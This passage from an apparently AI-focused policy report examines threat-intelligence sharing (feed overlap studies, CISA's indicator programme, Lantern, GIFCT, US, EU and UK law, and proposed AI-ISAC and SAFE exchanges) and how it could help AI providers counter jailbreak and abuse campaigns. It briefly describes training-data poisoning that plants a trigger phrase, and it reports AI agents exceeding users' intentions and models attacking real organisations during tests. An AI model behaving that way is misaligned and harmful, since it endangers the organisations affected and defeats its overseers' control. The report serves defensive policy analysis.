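Where feeds did overlap, they may not have been independent. One small feed of addresses used to guess passwords shared 93% of its entries with a much larger feed, which had usually listed them first. The small feed's operators may have copied some entries or observed the same attacks themselves.

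Expensive feeds also overlap very little. In *A different cup of TI?*, Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues (2020) studied two leading vendors in a market where such services cost roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year. In the last months of 2018, the second vendor listed 13% of the first vendor's indicators, while the first listed 1.3% of the second's.

The researchers then looked at 22 attacker groups that both vendors claimed to track. On average, the vendors had 2.8% of the internet addresses in common, 4.0% of the domain names and 2.5% of the file hashes. The highest overlap for any group was 21% of its addresses. Bouwman and colleagues matched the groups using a public list that shows which vendors' names refer to the same group. Errors in that list could have lowered the overlap, but probably not enough to explain such small numbers.

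### Wide coverage or poor coverage

Low overlap between feeds may mean that each covers a different part of the threat well, so a customer who buys several gets wide coverage. It may instead mean that each feed misses most of the attackers it should catch, and the few it does catch happen to differ from those in other feeds.

A small overlap between two feeds can mean that both miss most attackers or that they cover different ones. Two feeds might list 1,000 addresses each and have 30 (3%) in common. If both sampled the same population of attackers at random, each has found about 3% of it, and there are about 33,000 attackers in total. But if one feed covers attacks on banks and the other covers attacks on universities, there may be only 1,970 attackers, and each feed may be complete for its own field.

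Researchers can distinguish these cases by using an independent record of attacks. Li and colleagues used a network telescope, a block of more than 16 million internet addresses that are mostly unused. Ordinary users have little reason to contact these addresses, so a computer that contacts many of them in quick succession is probably scanning the internet.

In the first three months of 2018, the telescope recorded about 20.7 million scanning addresses, while the scanning feeds together listed about 425,000. The telescope's data confirmed 85% of the listed addresses, but the feeds missed more than 98% of the scanners it recorded.

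The 2% figure makes the feeds look somewhat worse than they were, because about two thirds of the scanners were fairly small and one infected computer may appear under several addresses over three months. But even among scanners that contacted more than 10,000 of the telescope's addresses in a day, all the feeds together listed only about 10%.

Nobody had a similar reference for the two paid vendors. Comparing the same 22 groups makes specialisation a weaker explanation but does not rule it out, since one vendor might have more customers in Europe and the other more in Asia. To find out, researchers could ask one group's victims for their records and check how many of the traces each vendor had listed before the attacks.

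### How late indicators arrive

Li and colleagues also used the telescope to measure the feeds' delay. Most scanning feeds typically listed an address one to three days after the telescope first recorded it, and the slowest took almost nine days. Larger feeds were not reliably faster. The hash feeds varied much more. Three were about as fast as VirusTotal, a service where security researchers upload suspicious files, but in another feed a quarter of the hashes appeared at least 1,680 days later than on VirusTotal.

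When both paid vendors listed the same indicator, the second listed it more than a month after the first on average. This average comes from only 44 indicators, so the exact delay is uncertain. A delay of that length would still be serious for AI providers, because the smaller groups of public jailbreaks that Shen's team tracked lasted only 42 days on average.

However, the vendors were competitors working separately, so the delay is closer to the head start the second vendor would have gained if the first had told it immediately. It does not show how long sharing takes. Low overlap is also partly an argument for sharing, because it means competitors mostly know different things, though the extra knowledge is useful only if the recipient faces the same attackers.

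During the COVID-19 pandemic, a volunteer community shared threat data, including a blocklist of internet domains. Bouwman and Le Pochat, in *Helping hands*, checked how many of these domains existing detection systems had already flagged when the volunteers listed them. The systems had flagged 58.4% of all the domains but only 25.1% of those related to COVID-19. The community therefore seems to have added most on a new subject that established services did not yet cover well. Some of the unflagged domains may have been harmless, though, so the figures don't show how many attacks the volunteers found first.

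### What users value

Bouwman and colleagues interviewed 14 security professionals in the Netherlands and Japan who used paid threat intelligence. Most worried more about wasting their analysts' time than about missing attacks. One said a paid source had "a negative value" because most of its alarms were false. Another tended to ignore a sharing community that sent emails constantly, but was likely to read a source that wrote twice a year.

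These answers support the Frontier Model Forum's preference for a few relevant warnings over a large volume of data. They also suggest why poor coverage can persist. An analyst who spends an hour on a false alarm will complain, but the customer may never learn about an attack that was missing from the feed. Fewer than half of those interviewed had set criteria for judging their sources, and one research manager relied on "a feeling of the analysts".

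The researchers compare this market with the one for anti-phishing services about a decade earlier. Each company believed it was protecting its clients well but missed most attacks because the companies did not share data. An AI provider that looks only at its own detections could make the same mistake.

Some users also valued informal exchanges between companies. A manager at an oil and gas company said that its network of similar firms often had information before its paid vendors. But an analyst at a bank said that peers at other companies have little time, so they may send only a short note or a list of indicators, while a vendor adds an explanation. AI providers may face the same choice between a quick warning and a complete one, and could send the indicators first and the analysis later.

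### A programme that depended on one contributor

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a free service through which companies and public bodies exchange indicators in a format that software can read. The inspector general's office of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS OIG) audits the programme every two years. Its figures show how unstable the sharing has been:

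| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* reports that the 2024 audit examined a 93% fall in sharing between 2020 and 2022, which CISA partly blamed on a federal partner that had stopped contributing. The auditors criticised CISA for doing too little to recruit participants. The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report* adds that information on the programme's funding was missing.

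DHS OIG's follow-up audit, *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), shows how much the programme depended on that partner. The partner had supplied about 9 million indicators and defensive measures, and when it stopped in 2022, the collection for federal agencies shrank by 99%. By contrast, when the programme lost half its participants in 2021, the amount shared fell by less than a fifth, so most of those who left had probably contributed little.

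Sharing recovered in 2024 because of another single contributor, a private cybersecurity platform that joined in March and supplied 89% of that year's public collection and 83% of the federal one. The platform passes on data from its own customers, so the original observations may have come from many organisations. But AIS could lose all of that data at once if the platform left.

The totals are also a poor measure of how useful the indicators were. The programme costs about $1 million a month to run, which works out to about $11 per item in 2023 and just over $1 in 2024, but a lower cost per item isn't better value if nobody can use the items. An earlier audit, DHS OIG (2022), found that CISA made limited progress in 2019 and 2020 in improving the quality of the information.

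Participants who spoke to the auditors for the 2025 report found AIS useful, but the auditors had asked 135 organisations for their views and only 10 replied, none of them federal. Organisations that had stopped following the service were probably among the least likely to answer.

### Abuse signals between platforms

Online platforms also share information about child sexual exploitation and terrorism. Lantern, run by an industry group called the Tech Coalition, lets companies share signals about accounts and content that may involve child sexual exploitation. A signal might be a username, an email address or a file hash. Companies use Lantern to find the same person on several services, so it resembles an exchange between AI providers more closely than an ordinary feed does.

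According to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern 2025 transparency report*, 28 technology companies and 3 financial institutions took part in Lantern in 2025. They shared nearly 1 million signals that year, bringing the total since the programme began to more than 2 million. The signals contributed to action against 31,504 accounts, 27,646 web addresses and 17,778 pieces of content in 2025.

That is about one action for every 13 signals. This isn't a success rate, because several companies can act on the same signal, and a signal about someone who uses only two services is of no use to the other members. The programme's totals imply about one action for every four signals before 2025. The drop could mean that the newer signals were less useful, that the companies had already dealt with the easier cases, or that they counted differently.

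Lantern's figures are more informative than those for AIS or the Frontier Model Forum, because they show what companies did with the information. They don't show how many of the accounts the companies would have found anyway, or separate AI providers from social networks, games companies and other members. The Tech Coalition's *2025 Year in review* (2025) lists AI-generated abuse among the emerging threats that the programme is expanding to address.

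The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded in 2017, runs a database of hashes for terrorist images and videos. A member that finds a propaganda video can add its hash so that other members can look for copies. Some of these hashes stay similar when someone resizes or lightly edits a file, unlike ordinary file hashes.

Microsoft, Google (which owns YouTube) and Meta (formerly Facebook) are now also AI providers. But GIFCT's founders set it up to protect services that host users' posts, so membership doesn't show that these companies check chatbot conversations against the database. A hash database would also be of limited use for images a model generates, because a new image has no earlier copy to match. It would work better on files that users upload to the model.

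### How one company's mistake can spread

Civil-liberties groups object that shared databases can spread one company's mistake to every member. If a moderator wrongly labels a video as terrorist propaganda, other platforms may remove it automatically. Even when a terrorist group did make a clip, platforms may wrongly remove it from a news report or a human rights archive. The person who posted the video may not know which company made the original decision, and if that company reverses it on appeal, the others may not find out.

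Threat feeds contain many mistakes that could spread in this way. Li and colleagues found addresses belonging to popular websites, including GitHub and Dropbox, in 21 of the 47 address feeds. A company that automatically blocked every address on these feeds would have cut its staff off from services they might need for work.

Suppose an AI provider shares the details of 10,000 banned accounts, and 1% of the bans were wrong. If each of the 100 innocent people also has an account at each of five other providers, and all five ban automatically, they will add 500 wrongful bans. If staff at each company review the accounts first and catch 90% of the mistakes, they will add 50.

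Companies that receive a shared signal are not obliged to act on it. Lantern's members are supposed to treat a signal as a lead and investigate it under their own rules, and GIFCT's members decide for themselves whether to remove a matching file. This is a good safeguard if the recipient looks for its own evidence, but a much weaker one if busy staff assume that the first company had a good reason for sharing the signal.

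Repeated reports can make the problem worse. If a second provider bans an account only because the first did, and then reports the ban as its own, a third provider will see two companies in agreement. Senders should therefore state in each report who made the original observation and whether they have confirmed it independently. Companies also need a way to withdraw a report, so that someone who wins an appeal at one provider doesn't have to appeal again at the next.

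The harm from a wrong signal depends on who receives it. Losing a chatbot account is annoying for most people but serious for someone whose business depends on it. Lantern made financial institutions permanent members after a pilot. This should help find people who profit from abuse, but a wrong signal could now also cause someone trouble with their bank.

### What carries over to AI providers

The results on account details probably carry over best to AI providers. Both they and the older programmes deal with email addresses, internet addresses and payment details, which can be matched exactly and go out of date in the same way. AI providers may even have an advantage, because only a few are large. A group that wants a capable model has far fewer targets than a scanner that can attack any computer on the internet, so it is more likely to appear at several companies.

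The results on overlap apply less well to prompts, because two jailbreaks can share an idea with hardly a word in common, while an address is either in both feeds or not. The overlap between two companies' collections would depend on how similar two prompts had to be to count as a match. A strict limit might give 2% and a loose one 40% for the same collections. Comparing the methods and groups that each company has found would be more useful.

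AI providers could still copy the network telescope's main advantage, a record of attacks that does not depend on the feeds. With the providers' permission, outside testers could run the same simulated abuse campaign at several of them, using a known number of accounts. The testers could then record how many accounts each provider found, whether it warned the others, and how long the warning took. This would measure coverage directly, at least for campaigns that resemble the simulated one.

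Sharing prompts raises a bigger privacy problem than sharing internet addresses. An address can identify a person, but a prompt might contain that person's medical history or an employer's source code. A company could share a hash of the prompt instead, but the recipient could then find only exact copies. In many cases it would be better to send a newly written example of the same jailbreak, without the customer's words. That would protect the customer but make it harder to search old logs for the original text.

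Free-riding is a risk in both settings because the sender has to check the information, get legal approval and accept some embarrassment, while the recipients get most of the benefit. In Lantern, eight of the 31 companies did not meet the programme's criteria for engagement in 2025, though some of them may have been among the five that joined that year.

A member that only receives information isn't always a problem, because using a warning doesn't stop others from using it too. Requiring every member to contribute equally would exclude small AI providers or encourage them to send worthless data. The greater danger is a large provider that sees many campaigns but doesn't report them and relies on its competitors' reports.

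AIS had well over 100 participants and still lost most of its data when one left. The Frontier Model Forum has only six members and could be at least as vulnerable. It could check by calculating how much of the past year's useful information would remain without its largest contributor, and publish the answer without naming the company.

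## Law, government channels and proposed institutions

Companies are more willing to share threat information when the legal risks are low. For AI providers, those risks involve competition law, customer privacy and their own contracts. In the United States, a 2015 law removes many of these risks for ordinary cybersecurity information, but it fits some jailbreaks poorly and was due to expire on 11 December 2026. The US government has also opened several channels of its own, mostly for other purposes, and people in the field disagree about what to build next.

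### Antitrust law

US antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain competition, such as fixing prices or jointly refusing to do business with someone. Exchanging technical details of an attack usually involves neither. In an April 2014 policy statement, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission said antitrust law should not block legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information. They saw such information as typically technical and very different from prices or business plans.

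The antitrust risk grows when companies decide together what to do about an attacker. Suppose one provider tells another that 300 accounts belong to a reseller. The second provider makes an independent decision if it checks its records and closes the matching accounts under its own rules. But if the two have agreed in advance to ban every reseller that either one names, a reseller could call this a boycott, especially if it had been selling access at a lower price.

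Distillation is harder still because the attacker sells a competing product. If several US companies agreed to cut off a Chinese developer, a court might view the agreement as a reasonable security measure or as an attempt to keep out a cheaper rival. This helps explain why the Frontier Model Forum's members have discussed how to identify distillation but not how to counter it.

In his testimony to Congress, Meserole asked for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust law, and said it would be especially valuable for sharing information about distillation. He also asked for guidance on export controls, which can restrict sending technical information to foreign companies or nationals. Those controls could become a practical problem if the Forum admitted a developer from outside the United States.

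The companies would benefit from guidance that gave them more freedom to coordinate, so their complaints about antitrust law warrant some caution. But the government could meet much of their request without giving them that freedom, by confirming that providers may exchange account traces and descriptions of methods as long as each decides for itself whom to ban.

### Privacy and contracts

Prompts and account details concern real people, including some whom the provider wrongly suspects of abuse. The Stored Communications Act, a US law from 1986, generally stops companies that carry or store communications for the public from disclosing their contents. The law has exceptions, for example when the user consents or the company needs to protect its own rights or property. How far the law covers conversations with a chatbot is unsettled.

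The same law treats account records differently from contents. A company may generally give records such as names and internet addresses to another business, but it needs a specific exception to give them to the government voluntarily. A provider could therefore find it easier to share a suspect's account details with a competitor than with the FBI.

A business customer's contract may also forbid the provider to share the customer's prompts. The provider can reserve a right to share evidence of abuse, but a hospital or law firm might refuse to sign such a contract. When someone steals a customer's API key, the thief's prompts appear in the logs alongside the customer's. The provider has to separate the two before it shares anything, or it may expose the customer's confidential work.

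### What the 2015 act protects

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies share threat information voluntarily with the US government and with each other, as Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) explains. It covers "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures", such as a detection rule or a repair. A company that follows the act's rules gets several protections:

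- Lawsuits: people generally cannot sue the company for sharing the information or for monitoring its own systems for security purposes.
- Antitrust: competitors may exchange the information, though the act does not permit boycotts, price-fixing or the exchange of customer lists.
- Public disclosure: nobody can obtain the information from the government through a freedom-of-information request.
- Regulation: the government may not use the information against companies in regulatory proceedings.
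- Legal privilege and trade secrets: the company does not give these up by sharing.

The act applies "notwithstanding any other provision of law", so it can override privacy statutes that would otherwise forbid the disclosure. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley Rein, describes this wording as critical to companies' confidence that they could share information without costly litigation. But a company must remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. An AI provider could send the email address linked to a stolen key, but would have to delete an unrelated medical question from the same log.

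A provider's legal protection depends partly on where it sends the information. CNAS (2026) notes that companies get stronger protection from lawsuits when they use designated channels at the Department of Homeland Security. But CAISI, the government's AI testing centre and the obvious place to send a new jailbreak, is part of the Commerce Department. A provider that wanted full protection might have to report through Homeland Security, which has less expertise in AI models.

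The limit on regulatory use is relevant to the Fable 5 case. There is no public evidence that Amazon sent its report under the act, but a company thinking of reporting a jailbreak would want to know in advance whether officials could use the report to restrict a product.

### Whether a jailbreak is a cyber threat indicator

The act defines a cyber threat indicator as information necessary to describe or identify, among other things, a security vulnerability or "a method of defeating a security control". A jailbreak may not count as such a method, because the act defines security controls as those that protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of an information system or the information in it. A safety classifier that stops a model from explaining how to grow a dangerous virus protects people outside the system. If a jailbreak gets past it, the system keeps running and nobody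 has stolen or altered any data.

The act could still be read to cover jailbreaks. A model that gives answers its developer has tried to block is no longer behaving as intended, which could count as a loss of integrity. The definition also includes any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat, unless another law prohibits disclosing it. However, the act excludes actions that only violate consumer terms of service, and some misuse of AI may fall under that exclusion.

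Going by the wording, the act seems to fit some kinds of information much better than others:

| Information a provider might share | Fit with the act | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen API keys and the thief's internet addresses | Strong | The thief gains unauthorised access to a system |
| A prompt that extracts another customer's data | Strong | It defeats a control on confidential information |
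| A method of extracting a model's hidden reasoning | Fairly strong | The reasoning is arguably confidential, though the attacker may be a paying customer |
| A jailbreak that a group uses to write malware | Arguable | The malware threatens other systems, but the jailbreak only helped to make it |
| A jailbreak that gives help with biological weapons | Weak | The main harm has nothing to do with an information system |
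| Accounts that write propaganda without a jailbreak | Weak | They may break only the terms of service |

A court could read the act more broadly. But its weak fit for biological weapons is a problem, because the Forum's members set up their exchange partly to address that risk. When they share a jailbreak related to biological weapons, they may have to rely on their own agreement and on general antitrust law. An agreement among six companies can stop them from suing each other, but it does not bind a customer whose prompts they have shared.

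The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, lists better sharing of threat information among 16 policy options in its November 2026 report, *AI and Cybersecurity*. The report notes that the 2015 act predates generative AI, which makes AI-specific threats difficult to report, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026).

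Congress has considered small changes to the act. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026) reports that the House's annual defence bill would extend the act through 2035, add a definition of AI and address the use of AI for cybersecurity. Defining AI would not by itself settle whether the act covers jailbreaks. Congress could settle that by adding safeguards on a model's outputs to the definition of a security control.

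### Whether the act is in force

At the start of December 2026, the act was in force only under a temporary extension to 11 December. Congress had not agreed on anything longer by 23 November, and whether it has since renewed the act is unconfirmed.

The protections have already lapsed twice, from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and from 31 January to 3 February 2026. The February renewal was retroactive to the original expiry date, according to Wiley Rein, so companies that shared information during the gaps seem to be protected. But they could not have counted on this when deciding whether to share.

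The main obstacle to a long renewal is in the Senate, where Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, wants the act to bar federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Other senators want a ten-year extension without additions. The House included its extension in the defence bill, but the Senate had not begun debating its version by early November. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) describes the bill's future as uncertain after the midterm elections, which left the Democrats poised to take control of both chambers.

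Companies can still share threat information if the act lapses. Mayer Brown (2025), another law firm, warned during the first lapse that losing the act's protections might discourage them. How much it discourages them is disputed. Thirty-five business associations told Congress in November that the speed of sharing depends on the legal certainty the act provides. But the head of the Cyber Threat Alliance, Michael Daniel, said in October that he had not seen much change without a long-term extension, Bureaucracy Times reports. Security companies exchange threat data through his group.

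Daniel's observation is useful because he sees the exchange directly, while the associations were lobbying for the renewal. It may apply less well to AI providers. Security companies that have exchanged indicators for years know what their lawyers will accept, but an AI provider may be deciding for the first time whether it can share customers' prompts. Experts who advised GAO said uncertainty about liability was a key reason companies hesitate to share information about AI tools.

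### The EU and the UK

The European Union has no equivalent of the 2015 act's broad protection from lawsuits and antitrust claims. NIS2, its main cybersecurity directive, requires member states to let the organisations it covers voluntarily exchange indicators, techniques and other threat information. The directive covers cloud companies but does not list AI developers as a separate category. Companies that share information under it must still follow competition and data protection law.

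Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), email addresses and IP addresses are usually personal data. A company can share them without consent if it has a legitimate interest, the sharing is necessary and the person's own interests do not outweigh it. The regulation's preamble gives fraud prevention and network security as examples of legitimate interests. A provider could probably justify sending another company the email address behind an account opened with a stolen card. It would have more trouble justifying sharing a whole conversation in which the same user described an illness. Stricter rules apply to data about criminal offences, so a shared list that labels people as criminals needs particular care.

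The EU's AI Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, but it does not require them to warn competitors that the same attackers might target next.

The UK has kept its own version of the GDPR, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made one kind of sharing easier. A company that needs to share personal data to detect or prevent crime no longer has to weigh its interest against the person's in each case. This would help with fraud and hacking, but less with propaganda that breaks a provider's rules without breaking the law. Competition law still applies, as it does in the EU.

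A provider with customers in all three places cannot rely on the US act alone, because protection in American courts does not stop a European regulator from fining it. It could share less about European users, or limit every report to the details that European law allows. The second approach is simpler and protects customers better, but it may leave out a detail that another provider needs to recognise the group.

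### US government channels

The US government has several ways to receive information about AI and security, but none was designed mainly to help AI providers recognise each other's attackers. CISA's Automated Indicator Sharing comes closest, since any company can use it to exchange internet addresses and file hashes.

CAISI's voluntary arrangements with developers are mostly useful for learning about models. Meserole's testimony cites a Guardian report from May 2026 on Commerce Department agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI (now SpaceXAI) to review models before release. A reviewer who finds the same weakness in two companies' models could warn both, but would have no logs showing who had exploited it.

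Under the June 2026 commitments that ended the controls on Fable 5, Anthropic must notify the government of malicious activity and significant jailbreaks. This is more like incident reporting than information sharing, because other providers benefit only if officials or Anthropic pass the information on. What Anthropic must report also depends on which jailbreaks count as significant, and it disagreed with the government about that in the Fable 5 case.

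The newest channel is Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities found with the help of AI. President Trump ordered its creation in June 2026, and it began work in July. The Treasury, CISA and the Department of War (the Defense Department) manage it, according to a legal guide on Mondaq. AI developers and critical infrastructure operators take part voluntarily.

Gold Eagle exists because AI models can find software flaws faster than people can deal with them. If three companies' models find the same flaw in hospital software, Gold Eagle is meant to confirm it, merge the duplicate reports and help the software's maker get a fix to the hospitals that need it most urgently. It discloses flaws through a Carnegie Mellon University platform that CISA already used for disclosure.

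A campaign against an AI system cannot be reported and patched as a software flaw. If a group uses 400 fake accounts to jailbreak the model that found the hospital flaw, Gold Eagle can still reduce the harm, because the flaw is useless to the group once hospitals have repaired it. But it would not tell a second AI provider which accounts to look for. The Mondaq guide also stresses that companies should continue to report active incidents through other channels.

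Even so, Gold Eagle depends on the same law. In July, industry associations told House leaders that the administration considered the programme fundamentally at risk without the 2015 act, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). Gold Eagle fits the act's definitions much better than a jailbreak exchange would, because a software flaw is plainly a security vulnerability.

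A separate rule will require larger companies in 16 critical sectors, including information technology, to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. The National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected effective date. An intrusion that exposed a provider's stored conversations could well qualify as a substantial incident, but a jailbreak campaign run from ordinary paid accounts probably would not, because it need not compromise the provider's systems.

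### The White House task force

A White House AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, has been considering how to encourage more reporting. Its three subcommittees deal with private infrastructure operators, incident reporting and response, and law enforcement. On 12 November, members discussed how banks, energy companies and emergency services could disclose AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which relies on Reuters.

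The task force also discussed national standards for how AI developers report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. These standards would be more directly relevant to attack campaigns because they cover the companies that hold the prompts and account records. By mid-November, the task force had announced no new rule or legal protection.

CISA was missing from public discussions of the task force, although it runs the main federal channel for threat indicators and will receive the new compulsory reports. Geller (2026) reports in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that experts worry CISA's absence could hamper work with infrastructure operators. The absence could also lead the task force to design a channel that duplicates CISA's.

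### Proposals for a new exchange

Meserole would rather strengthen existing channels than build new ones, mainly because that would be faster. He sees the Forum's exchange and CAISI's arrangements as complements to the ISACs that other industries use. On this view, the government should clarify the law and make sure existing bodies can handle information about frontier models. The Forum runs one of the channels he wants to strengthen, so it has an interest in the outcome.

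The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), led by the Department of Homeland Security, to share information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure. As proposed, it would mainly serve organisations that use AI, such as a power company checking whether its new software assistant is vulnerable.

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, argue for an AI-ISAC through which frontier AI developers and national security agencies would share information with each other. They are concerned about attackers who secretly alter a model, for example by planting text in its training data so that a certain phrase triggers harmful behaviour. They cite research by Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough to do this in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

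This kind of attack is a strong reason to include developers. Several companies may collect the same public web pages, so one set of planted documents could affect all their models. An intelligence agency might know who planted the documents, but only the developers could check whether they had trained on them. A centre that served only banks and power companies would not pass the agency's information to developers or collect their findings.

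The Action Plan proposed an AI-ISAC, and Banerjee and Aarne were still asking the government to establish it in 2026. It is unconfirmed whether the centre had begun work by December.

The Open Secure AI Alliance, a group led by the chip company Nvidia, announced the third proposal, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), on 4 August 2026. Infosecurity Magazine describes a draft under which members would report AI security incidents and near misses confidentially, notify affected organisations promptly and analyse the causes together. SAFE could then publish tests, detection rules and guidance for everyone. SAFE would cover both open and proprietary systems, and its governance would prevent any single company from controlling the findings.

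SAFE's supporters have mainly AI agents in mind, which carry out tasks with little supervision and sometimes go beyond what their users intended. One security researcher quoted in the article argues that such failures often leave no signature to match and no flaw to patch, so near misses would be the most valuable reports. A provider could learn a great deal about weak safeguards from such reports, but it would learn less about organised attackers unless members also reported who had exploited the weakness and from which accounts.

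The proposals rest on different evidence. Meserole relies on the Forum's experience of getting six competitors to share, though the Forum has published no figures on the results. Banerjee and Aarne show that an attack is technically possible and that governments have reasons to attempt it, but they don't show that a new centre would stop one. SAFE's supporters point to incidents in 2026 in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models attacked real organisations during tests. Those incidents show that companies have lessons to share, but companies might not send them to a group of more than 120 organisations.

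The disagreement is partly about which problem matters most. The Forum lets a few companies exchange dangerous jailbreaks, an AI-ISAC could bring in intelligence agencies, and SAFE could spread general lessons widely. All three could coexist, but the same few investigators at each AI company would probably have to write the reports for all of them. If each body required its own form, a tired investigator might send a careful report to only one.

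### How experts ranked information sharing

*AI Security Priorities* gives some evidence of how much the field values this work. Researchers from RAND, the AI security company Irregular and other organisations interviewed leaders in industry, government and civil society, then refined the results in a workshop. More than 20 people contributed. They scored possible priorities for importance and for cost-effectiveness (the security benefit relative to the effort and resources required).

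"Advance information and incident sharing" ranked second for importance, behind a national strategy to deter other countries from stealing or sabotaging AI. It ranked sixth for cost-effectiveness, where a public collection of security tools and guidance came first. Participants may have ranked it lower on that measure because they thought a trusted exchange would be difficult or expensive to build, whereas publishing tools and guidance is fairly easy.

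The ranking summarizes the informed opinions of a small group, and it cannot show that sharing prevents attacks. The category also includes incident reports and sharing with governments and other industries, so a participant who cared only about compulsory reporting could have scored it highly.

Irregular sells testing and auditing to AI companies, and its staff helped design the interviews and the workshop. RAND had independent reviewers check whether this had influenced the recommendations. This conflict of interest is a bigger concern for the high ranking of security testing, which Irregular sells, than for information sharing.

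### Who takes part

The existing arrangements cover the largest US developers best. Gold Eagle reaches somewhat further than the Forum, because it includes developers of open-source models. The Straits Times' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says* reports that the White House's cyber director, Sean Cairncross, did not name these developers. But Gold Eagle's members receive warnings about flawed software, which would not help them recognise a banned group that has just opened an account.

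Attackers may turn next to the companies with the least access to shared intelligence. A small provider may have no investigators and belong to no private exchange. A reseller sees its own customers' identities but may have a commercial reason not to ask about them. US companies accuse several Chinese developers of running campaigns, so they are unlikely to send them working jailbreaks. But criminals can still use those developers' models, so some warnings about fraud or biological weapons might be worth passing on through a government or a neutral body.

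| Company or group | Frontier Model Forum exchange | Government channels | Other routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI | Members | Several have voluntary arrangements with the US government | Direct warnings to each other |
| SpaceXAI | Not a member | Commerce Department agreement on reviewing models, made as xAI | Direct warnings; an email address for jailbreak reports |
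| Mistral (France) | Not a member | EU incident reporting, for any model that meets the AI Act's threshold | Direct warnings; SAFE, if it opens |
| Chinese developers | Not members; US companies accuse several of distillation | No US sharing arrangement confirmed | Public threat reports |
| Hosts of open-weight models | Only hosts that are members, such as Amazon and Microsoft | Gold Eagle includes some developers of open models, but has not named them | SAFE, if it opens |
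| Resellers of model access | No separate role | No AI-specific channel confirmed | Warnings from the provider whose model they resell |
| Small providers | Not members; the Forum plans a pilot for outside companies | Automated Indicator Sharing, which is free to join | Public threat reports; SAFE, if it opens |
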